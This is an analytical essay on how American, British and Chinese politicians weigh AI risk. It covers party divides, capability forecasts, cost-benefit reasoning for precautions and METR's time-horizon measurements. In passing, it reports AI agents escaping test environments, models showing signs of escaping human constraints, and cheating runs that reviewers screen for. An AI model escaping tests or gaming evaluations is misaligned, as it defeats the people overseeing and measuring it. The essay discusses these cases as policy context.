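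Sanders and Hawley both quote Bill Gates's prediction that people won't be needed "for most things," and Sanders also quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs. Both senators think tech billionaires put profit above everything, so it's a little odd that they accept these forecasts so readily. They treat them as admissions, because a businessman who says his product will put people out of work seems to be speaking against his own interest. But a forecast that AI will do all work also promotes AI to investors. Sanders has better support for his warnings about extinction, for which he cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists whose standing doesn't depend on selling AI. Hinton told senators in September that Congress had about a year to act, according to *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026).

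### Trump's case for AI, and its new name

On September 14, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, Trump published six posts about AI. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, quotes him as saying that the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation of his ties to Russia. He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the United States must not lose the AI race with China.

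Trump's reasons for rejecting warnings about AI have little to do with how capable it will be. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) writes that AI suits Trump's instincts almost perfectly because it offers a race that America is winning, huge building projects, a booming stock market and tech leaders competing for his attention. The warnings came from experts telling him no, so he could easily fit them into a story about enemies that he has told for a decade. In Basu's account, Trump now sees the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

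Trump's one argument about incentives was to ask why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." Other Republicans attribute the warnings to self-interest. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found that many in Congress trust the technology, distrust the largest AI companies and regard the talk of apocalypse as a money grab. The two explanations conflict, because regulation that would bankrupt the companies can't also enrich them by protecting them from smaller rivals. The second explanation is defensible, since large firms can often afford compliance costs that small ones can't, but it doesn't explain why researchers such as Coxon gave up equity to give the same warnings.

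A week after the posts, on September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also rejected global control of the technology and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins," a line Stan quoted from Fox News.

Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, the social network he owns, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence." "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the executive order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), cites no other consultation. The order requires agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old one.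 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the order followed a White House summit with tech executives, who also signed a separate accord. A page that Trump posted carries the signatures of leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They include Amodei, whom Trump had accused two weeks earlier of pretending to be a "perfect little angel."

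In October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY," but he did not say what would happen to them. The order binds only federal agencies, but some business leaders have adopted the new name voluntarily (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'*). Musk said he would rename his AI unit SpaceXSI.

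Trump's place in the table is based on his other statements, since his only stated reason for dropping the old name was that it sounded fake, which isn't a forecast. He thinks whoever leads in AI will win, which makes sense only if AI becomes enormously powerful. He also told an audience of tech executives that "the robots will not be taking over," though in December he called for a little care.

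### Danger without a forecast

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has opposed the AI industry without predicting much about AI. In July 2025 she abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz on a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and helped defeat the ban. She said it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives." Creators matter in Tennessee because of Nashville's music industry, and the state has a law against using AI to imitate a performer's voice without permission. Voice cloning already works well, so Blackburn's case would hold even if AI stopped improving.

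Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "we need AI to flourish," and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking." He doesn't sound alarmed, but he also sponsors a bill with Ted Lieu that would require developers to build in a way for people to shut an AI system down, which makes sense only if such a system could get out of hand. Moran doesn't have to take a position on how fast AI will progress to support this requirement, because a company could need a shutdown mechanism for a system no more capable than the agents that escaped their tests in the summer of 2026.

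Many Democrats who called for action in September argued in a similar way. Greg Landsman of Ohio told Solender that reducing the national debt would take decades and enormous political courage, while regulating AI was "so straightforward," because even the industry wanted it. Joe Morelle of New York called AI an enormous issue and a top priority for the next Congress. Neither statement includes a view of how fast AI will improve. Leaving that out makes it easy to gather support, but it postpones the hard part, which is choosing a specific rule. Whether to license, audit or pause models depends a good deal on what one expects them to do.

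### Doubt without alarm

Vice President JD Vance defended AI in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Asked how people would cope with feeling obsolete, Vance said new technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. He said people predicted in the 1970s that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, yet the country now has more tellers than it did then, doing somewhat different jobs. He also suggested that truck drivers might sleep more and work the last miles of a delivery instead of staring at a highway.

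*Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, an article in the policy writer Matthew Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring, disputes the bank teller example. Employment of bank tellers did keep rising for years after the cash machine was introduced, but it peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. The prediction that tellers would lose their jobs was more premature than wrong. Driverless taxis already handle city streets, so there is no clear technical barrier to automating the last miles of a truck route either, and much of the productivity gain would come from not needing a driver. The article also points out that moving car parts production to Mexico made the American auto industry more productive, but that Vance would never accept this as an answer to a town that lost its factory.

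Vance's argument works best if AI remains a tool that leaves a large part of every job to a person. If AI could do the whole job, the comparison to bank tellers would no longer fit. Vance is usually called an optimist about AI, but he is in the lower row of the table because his optimism about its effects depends on AI not becoming too capable. Slow Boring credits him for engaging with the subject at all, which it said few Democrats were doing then.

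David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, was more explicit in August 2025, when he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." He argued that they had predicted one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but several companies' models had instead reached similar levels. This is a real argument about recursive self-improvement, and it described the market fairly, but it does less to rule out danger than Sacks suggested, because five companies with similar models can all improve quickly at the same time. By September 2026 he was criticizing the people making the forecast rather than the forecast itself. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election and to competition from freely available models.

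The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong gave a similar reason, saying that people with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. That lawmaker and Sacks would disagree about whether Congress should act, but both judge the forecast by the person presenting it. This method saves time and may be the only practical one for a busy legislator. However, it fails when an unreliable messenger is right, and it provides no evidence about what AI can do in a test.

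### Why expecting more does not mean fearing more

Trump, Sanders and Bannon all expect AI to transform the world, and only two of them want to stop it. A little arithmetic shows why there's nothing inconsistent in that. The chance of a catastrophe caused by far more capable AI is the chance that such AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe once it is here:

P(catastrophe) = P(far more capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given such AI)

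Suppose an enthusiast puts the first number at 90% and the second at 1%. The product is 0.9%. A skeptic who gives far more capable AI only a 20% chance, but thinks it would be catastrophic one time in five, gets 4%. The skeptic expects much less from AI and has more than four times as much reason to worry. (These numbers are invented for illustration. No politician in the table has given both.)

Politicians mostly disagree about the second number, and their estimates of it seem to depend on whom they trust. Trump trusts himself and American companies, at least while they stay on his side. Hawley thinks the companies will use whatever power they get. Sanders agrees with Hawley about the companies and also believes the scientists who say nobody knows how to keep such a system under control. A new record on a capability test would raise the first number but wouldn't by itself change any of these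 views, so Trump could welcome a result that alarmed Sanders.

Politicians' positions also depend on whether they think slowing down would help. In the same interview with Douthat, Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, because China might continue and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can oppose every restriction on it because of this concern about China. The argument also assumes that China would not stop and that unrestricted American AI would be safer than Chinese AI, and neither assumption follows from a belief in rapid progress.

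### Why the split crosses party lines

Hawley spoke in June 2026 at the national convention of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers and was once a dependable ally of Democrats. He told the members that "mega corporations" had lost their moral compass, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). Hawley expects AI to take truck drivers' jobs, a view closer to Sanders's than to that of his fellow Republican Vice President Vance, who expects AI to give drivers more sleep.

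*Religion and family.* Hawley told Compact that his faith was "pretty central" to his views, and that he judges any technology by whether it respects each person's worth, protects meaningful work and helps the poor. He especially objects to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as aging and death. "We are, when all is said and done, creatures—not gods," he told the 2025 conference. *The right's looming war over AI*, from the Christian news organization WORLD, reported that he was far from the only speaker there to denounce it. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, called for a literal holy war against AI developers. The program also included a technologist who compared the founders of tech companies to the nation's founders. Miller and the technologist are both on the American right but agree on almost nothing about AI.

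Concern for children brings many people who have no interest in transhumanism into the debate over AI. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for Hawley's bill on chatbots that harm minors. By June the full Senate had not voted on it, and Hawley blamed pressure from tech companies.

Competition with China divides both parties, though it influences Republicans more. Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026) described lawmakers as split over whether to slow development, and its headline included the warning that China was going to "eat our lunch." Sanders draws the opposite lesson, comparing the rivalry to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful but limited, because inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can check what a company is training inside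 a data center.

*State and federal power.* *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order Trump signed in December 2025 and published in the Federal Register, aimed to curb state AI laws. Its opening lines connect American leadership in AI with national security and "dominance across many domains." A Republican president was using federal power over the states, which many conservatives distrust, to help an industry that some of them distrust even more. Hawley praised states that had acted to protect children and the electricity supply. He often tells the story of Festus, a Missouri city of about 14,000 people, where the council approved a $6 billion data center after hours of objections from residents. A few weeks later, voters removed every council member who was up for reelection. Such results can give Republican senators an electoral reason to be wary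 of the industry, whether or not they have a view on superintelligence.

Sanders says there is no federal AI law because the AI industry had already spent more than $185 million to keep the government from protecting people. He doesn't break down the figure, and not all AI money in politics has that purpose, since Anthropic has paid for a campaign in favor of safeguards. Donors with opposite aims give politicians in both parties a reason to take either side. It is harder to know whether the money changes anyone's position. A senator who receives money from AI investors and opposes regulation may have opposed it anyway, and the investors may have chosen him for that reason.

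These pressures explain why Hawley's position causes trouble for Republicans. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, described his "populist push" against AI as exposing a split in the party. He hasn't moved toward the Democrats on other subjects. The commitments to workers, churches and families that he held before AI became a political issue happen to lead him to the same position on AI as Sanders.

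### What counts of speeches and votes can show

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. It found 1,557 in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, an increase of 21%. These are the best-known numbers on how politicians discuss AI, but they show only that legislators talked about it more. They can't support the claim that party matters little, because the count doesn't distinguish a speech about extinction from one about a new research center. The count also ends well before the events of 2026.

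More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW in September that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). A dozen is about one in twenty of the roughly 270 Republicans then in Congress. The true share could be much higher, because many members were never asked and contradicting the president is politically risky. Taking the risks "seriously" is also a weak criterion, which both Moran and Bannon would meet.

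Votes in Congress are even less informative. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state laws and the committee's 22 to 0 vote on chatbots were too lopsided to show who disagrees with whom, and neither required anyone to take a position on how capable AI will become. A recorded vote on Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would be more informative, though members often vote on a bill for reasons unrelated to its subject.

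The evidence for the table is limited to op-eds, posts and interviews, mostly from politicians who have made AI one of their subjects, and reporters tend to quote the striking statements. Hawley and Blackburn show that a Republican can see grave danger in AI, but not how many Republicans do. A proper test would take a full year of speeches and hearings, remove the speakers' names and parties, and have several readers score each passage on the two questions in the table. The claim would have good support if party predicted those scores poorly.

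### Britain and China

British politicians have addressed superintelligence more directly than most members of Congress. In December 2025 the campaign group ControlAI announced that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed its statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI and warning that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signers include Des Browne, a former Labour defense secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer. Because the warning is conditional, signers have to believe that superintelligence would be dangerous if someone built it, but they need no opinion on whether anyone will do so by 2030 or ever.

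The signers were a small minority of the roughly 1,500 members of the two Houses, and ControlAI had lobbied for their support, so the list doesn't measure opinion in Parliament. But it shows that both Labour and Conservative politicians can take up the subject when no national leader has made it a test of loyalty. The China argument is also weaker in Britain, because few people think Britain will win a race to superintelligence. A British politician therefore risks less by asking everyone to stop.

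*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay weakens the claim, made in American debates, that China's leaders are racing ahead without such worries. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

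The essay doesn't commit China to anything. Qiushi prints what the party is willing to have people read, so the essay is better evidence that officials consider the danger an acceptable subject than that they would slow down because of it. Other Chinese officials talk about AI much as Trump does. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called it "the main battleground for global technological competition," in AFP's translation, and singled out the hacking abilities of American models. He feared what foreign powers could do with AI. A government that holds both views might welcome an agreement with Washington, or it might decide that letting the Americans build dangerous AI first would be worse than building it itself.

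## The claim that taking AI seriously means expecting rapid gains

People who say that a politician can't take AI seriously without expecting rapid gains may be making any of three demands:

- that the politician know what AI can do today
- that the politician give rapid progress a substantial probability
- that the politician assume it will happen

Learning what AI can do, giving rapid progress a substantial probability, and assuming it will happen are easy to confuse in an argument, but they require very different things. A legislator could learn what AI can do by spending an afternoon with an AI agent and a staff member who knows how to use one, and could still expect progress to stop next year. Someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at 30% gives it a substantial probability but still thinks it probably won't happen. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong doesn't assume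 that Coxon's forecasts will come true, but the lawmaker's reported remarks are consistent with giving rapid progress a one-in-three chance.

### Mowshowitz's three pills

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes this claim bluntly in his August 2026 essay *The Three AI Pills*. The title borrows internet slang in which "taking a pill" means accepting an idea that changes how one sees the world. People who take the "AI pill" accept what AI can already do. Those who take the "AGI pill" also accept that it will be able to do a lot more. Those who take the "ASI pill" (for artificial superintelligence) further accept that AI will do almost everything better than any human, within the lifetimes of people now alive. Mowshowitz has taken all three. He thinks most people haven't taken even the AI pill, because they tried ChatGPT on trivial tasks years ago, remember its mistakes and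 have never heard of coding agents.

He thinks it is reasonable to stop at the AGI pill or to go on to the ASI pill, but not to refuse the AGI pill. He argues that people who refuse it point to some detail that AI handles badly and assume nobody will fix it, or call AI too expensive for a job without noticing how fast the price of a given level of ability falls. He quotes Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, who complains that people still debate whether AI could make mathematical breakthroughs or escape a test environment and start hacking, which Ball considers long settled.

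The AGI pill combines two claims. One is that AI will get better than it is now, which is very hard to deny. The other is that it is advancing rapidly and will come to do most digital work, eliminating many current jobs. A person could reasonably accept the first and doubt the second, and Mowshowitz's "No" is convincing only for the first. A reader of *The Three AI Pills* similarly asked why Mowshowitz uses the term AGI for the view that AI will do more than it does today, since an AI could do a great deal more and still not do everything a person can.

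Mowshowitz is more patient with people who don't expect superintelligence. He thinks their view is wrong but coherent, and says he would move toward it if AI showed clearly diminishing returns for a sustained period. He asks them to write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never do. This is a fair request because it turns a general doubt into a claim that events can refute. Some readers gave reasons for their doubt. One compared intelligence to roundness, since an object can always get rounder but each improvement matters less than the last. Another expected AI to surpass people in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate unlimited practice material, but to improve slowly wherever data is scarce.

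He also concedes that most measures under serious discussion in August 2026 need only the AGI pill, a point that matters more for politics than the rest of the essay. His examples include safety testing, audits, disclosure rules, liability, enforcement of export controls and preparation for diplomacy, and he considers the downsides of all of them small relative to what they would achieve. The ASI pill is needed for steps with "real downsides," such as an international pause on developing the most advanced models.

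The concession soon became outdated. In September, the week Coxon resigned, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, and *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, called it no longer so crazy to think that one might pass. Senator Slotkin called for a pause in December. The agenda now also included measures that do require a stronger belief about the future.

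### Yglesias's demand to prepare for several futures

Matthew Yglesias wants politicians to think flexibly enough to cope with a range of outcomes, rather than assume rapid gains. In the Slow Boring article that criticized Vance's bank-teller example, he allows that AI progress might slow sharply or fail to pan out, might bring about a "normal" economic transformation, or might accelerate into a singularity (progress so fast that nobody can foresee the result) or global doom.

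His best example is the payroll tax, which finances Social Security and Medicare. If AI takes over work that people now get paid for, the country could become richer while wages shrink as a share of the economy, and both programs would run out of money sooner. A senator can plan for that possibility without believing that it will happen.

Preparing for every future is hard, though, as Yglesias himself has said. In *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block*, published on Slow Boring in February 2026, he describes an idea for an article about schools. If AI reduced the demand for lawyers and accountants, more talented people might become teachers. But the same change could make a traditional education less valuable, and AI would keep advancing during the years it took teaching to attract better recruits. He concluded that nearly every debate about medium-run policy turns into an argument about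 where AI is going.

In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) compared Matt Yglesias to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equal piles of hay. DeLong expects AI to matter more than Bitcoin did, but sees no evidence of a "rapid total overturning of human society." Because this point is about how widely AI has spread and with what effects, it counts much less against someone who thinks capability will keep growing than against someone who thinks society has already been transformed.

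Governments have tried to do what Yglesias asks by writing scenarios. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out the OECD's four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* and judged the evidence too weak to discount any of them. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 needs a lot of human help to do tasks that take a person hours. If it continues, AI does many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work generally. Their evidence ends in October 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, so a stall would now begin from a higher level.

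GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the British government's science office published in June, includes no trajectory in which AI progress stalls. In its slowest trajectory progress only slows, and the report lists continued growth in capability as a finding. The British scenarios are therefore closer to the modest half of Mowshowitz's AGI pill than the OECD's are. They also treat harm as separate from speed, since in one of the two slow scenarios AI still disrupts many jobs and security measures struggle to contain its misuse.

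Officials can use such scenarios to find policies that work in all of them. But neither set includes probabilities, so officials cannot tell whether a policy that helps in only one scenario is worth funding.

### Expecting no further progress is also a forecast

A legislator who writes a law for the AI of 2026 and plans to leave it unchanged for ten years assumes that AI in 2036 will resemble AI now, or at least that the differences won't matter to the law. That assumption needs evidence as much as the opposite one does, though it may not feel like speculation to the legislator.

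*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post in Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, develops this argument against a popular reply to AI forecasts, that all exponential growth eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The post grants that growth must flatten at some point, as airspeed records did at about 3,500 kilometers per hour. The dispute is about when it will flatten, which forecasters have a poor record of predicting. Year after year, official projections showed falling birth rates leveling off and the growth of solar power slowing down, but both trends continued.

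Alexander then gives people who expect AI to level off a choice. If they claim to understand what drives progress, they should present their model, with figures for things such as the growth of data centers and improvements in algorithms. If they don't claim to understand it, they should use a neutral default. He proposes Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. For a trend that is *a* years old, one simple version of the rule is

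P(trend changes within *t* more years) = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend is seven years old and the chance that it changes within two more years is 2/9, or 22%, which is Alexander's figure. The same formula gives 36% for four years.

These numbers are uncertain. Alexander isn't sure what the underlying distribution means for AI, and dating the trend from 2017 lowers the two-year figure to 18%. A trend can also change by speeding up, so 22% is not the chance of a slowdown. But the argument still shows its main point, that assuming the trend will stop soon is no more neutral than assuming it will continue.

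Some researchers have tried to support the case for a slowdown with data. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's task-length measurements to estimate when growth passes its fastest point. It doesn't claim that a plateau is certain. Whether or not the curve holds up, this is the right kind of evidence for a slowdown, because measurements of new models can prove it wrong.

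A default 36% chance of change within four years is too high to assume continuity, but it also doesn't justify treating rapid progress as certain. Alexander expects fast progress, yet in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he leaves room for very late dates, past 2045, partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything." If taking AI seriously required assuming rapid progress, he would not count as taking it seriously.

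### How much probability a precaution needs

Governments have to decide how likely rapid AI progress must be before they should act on it. Meteorologists have a standard way to answer this kind of question, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it with examples such as a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane.

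Suppose a precaution costs C. If progress is rapid, it averts a loss of L, and if progress is slow, it averts nothing. A government that buys the precaution pays C either way. A government that doesn't buy it faces an expected loss of *p* × L, where *p* is the probability of rapid progress. Buying is the better choice when *p* × L is greater than C, or

*p* > C / L

A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss it would avert is greater than the ratio of its cost to that loss. If it costs 1 and would avert a loss of 10, the probability must be above 10%. If it costs 50 and would avert a loss of 100, the probability must be above 50%, even though the loss is ten times as large. The table gives the expected loss that each precaution would avert.

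| Probability of rapid progress | Costs 1, averts 10 | Costs 50, averts 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 (not worth buying) | 5 (not worth buying) |
| 20% | 2 (worth buying) | 20 (not worth buying) |
| 40% | 4 (worth buying) | 40 (not worth buying) |
| 60% | 6 (worth buying) | 60 (worth buying) |

The less burdensome precaution might be a rule that companies report any AI agent that escapes a test, and the more burdensome one a halt of several years on training the most powerful models. The numbers are invented, and L has to be an average. If rapid progress would lead to a disaster with a loss of 1,000 only one time in ten, then L is 100. A senator who puts the chance of rapid progress at 20% and one who puts it at 60% should both vote for the reporting rule, but they would disagree about the halt.

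So cheap measures require only that people give rapid progress a substantial probability, which can be as low as 10%. Costly measures require a higher one. Nothing on the list requires assuming that rapid progress will happen, and that assumption would make decisions worse. Setting *p* to 100% justifies spending 99 to avert a loss of 100. Assuming that AI will stay as it is sets *p* to zero, which rules out spending even 1 to avert a loss of a million.

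Dean Ball has reasoned roughly this way, though without the numbers. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he says he needs more confidence in a prediction to recommend a policy with real downsides than to act on it in his own life. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, because he wasn't confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat. He said publicly that he would reconsider if models became able to reflect on their work, catch mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI's o1 then did so, and a year later he supported the bill's successor, SB 53.

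People who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about a bill because they estimate its costs differently. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball thinks that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, and also that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive." His caution comes from a high estimate of C. He argues that regulation is hard to undo, and that SB 1047 would have written into law computing-power thresholds that were out of date before the governor vetoed it. Mowshowitz calls most current proposals low-cost, which Ball would question.

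### Objections to the calculation

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against a record of past forecasts. If they give frost a 10% chance on each of a hundred nights, it should come on about ten of them. Rapid AI progress will happen once or not at all, so *p* is a judgment that can't be corrected in this way. L is even harder to estimate, since Palmer and Richardson have to assume that a user can put a number on it, including on human suffering.

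*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much the United States should spend to lower the risk of human extinction from AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade and that spending could remove half of it, and finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Halving the assumed risk lowers that to 8.3%. He then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best amount to spend was zero.

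Jones reads this as a case for spending much more, and on average it is. A legislator could also read it as a warning that the answer depends on unknown inputs. The zeros came from runs in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it, and nobody has measured either well.

Precautions can also fail, and they can do damage. If a precaution works only a fraction *e* of the time and causes harm H, the condition becomes

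*p* > (C + H) / (*e* × L)

Suppose both precautions in the table work half the time and do no harm. The less burdensome one is now worth taking if the probability of rapid progress is above 20%, which many people would still grant. The more burdensome one would require a probability above 100%, so it is never worth taking. Supporters of a pause therefore have to show that it would work, however likely rapid progress is.

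The harm may also depend on how fast AI progresses. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten of a plan to slow AI down, one reader pointed out that doing so a decade ago would have deprived the world of AlphaFold, an AI system that greatly helped biomedical research. Another replied that nobody needs to slow down such a narrow system. Others worried about an enforcement agency with a big budget and the power to raid data centers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in few hands could make some risks worse if progress is slow.

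One way around this is to agree now on the conditions that would trigger action later. A self-described skeptic in the same discussion promised to support some level of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or created security threats far beyond those of Claude Mythos. A law with triggers like these would impose little burden if AI progressed slowly. But growth and unemployment reflect how widely AI is used, which can lag behind its capabilities by years, so a company could train a dangerous model long before either figure moved.

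The most serious objection is that a large enough L can justify anything. Valuing about 340 million Americans at $10 million each makes their extinction a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A $34 billion precaution that is sure to work would then be worth its cost even if the probability of extinction were one in 100,000, which is far too small for anyone to estimate. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even on the very low estimate of the danger that they attribute to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. They assume that the money removes the risk entirely. Jones doesn't, which helps explain why so many of his results are zero.

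Lawyers met the same problem when people sued to stop a particle accelerator over fears that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) finds that an ordinary cost–benefit analysis looks extremely unfavorable for the accelerator, even before counting future generations. The judge Richard Posner had conjectured that people might ask for no compensation for bearing a minuscule risk, which would avoid this result. The article rejects that idea, arguing that a death is just as bad when it was unlikely. Physicists ran the accelerator anyway. Reasoning from tiny chances of catastrophe can also support opposite policies, since someone else can propose a tiny chance that slowing AI will prevent the cure for a plague that would have killed everyone.

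This objection has little force against the reporting rule, which is worthwhile at a 10% probability even if the loss is only ten times its cost. One way to test a measure is to leave extinction out of L and count only the kinds of loss that have already begun, such as damage from hacking. If the measure is still worthwhile, the case for it doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. A halt on the most powerful models probably fails this test, so its supporters have to argue that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny, as Evan Hubinger did when he put it above 10%.

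## How measured trends become forecasts of AI capability

Anyone weighing a precaution against rapid AI progress needs to estimate how likely that progress is, and many people base their estimates on the same chart. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, plots the length of task that each leading model can complete against the model's release date, and that length has risen steeply. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI down, and they count Senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the campaign's advocates.

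### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

METR first times people on a set of tasks. In January 2026 it expanded the set to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. Typically, about four people try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid human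 times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then connects each model to software that lets it write and run code, gives it six attempts at every task, and has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The time a model takes does not affect its score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

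METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes. α reflects how good the model is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

METR originally estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so doubling the length of a task from 2 hours 17 minutes lowers the predicted success rate from 50% to about 36%. The curve is an average over many tasks. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks with lengths near its horizon,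 always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth it found is not built into its method.

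### How fast, and how sure

Press reports often give the doubling time as four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes that figure to the original chart. But Kwa and colleagues reported about seven months for the period since 2019, and said growth might have sped up since 2024. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it published doubling times for three periods, some with confidence intervals.

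| Models released | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Trends that start later show faster progress, which supports people who think AI is accelerating. But the table also shows how much the measured rate depends on the tasks. For models since 2023, changing the task suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth, mostly because old models scored worse on the new tasks and recent ones scored better. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also re-measured only 14 of its 33 models.

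The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take a person eight hours or more. This made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

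The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would change if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, since those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR.

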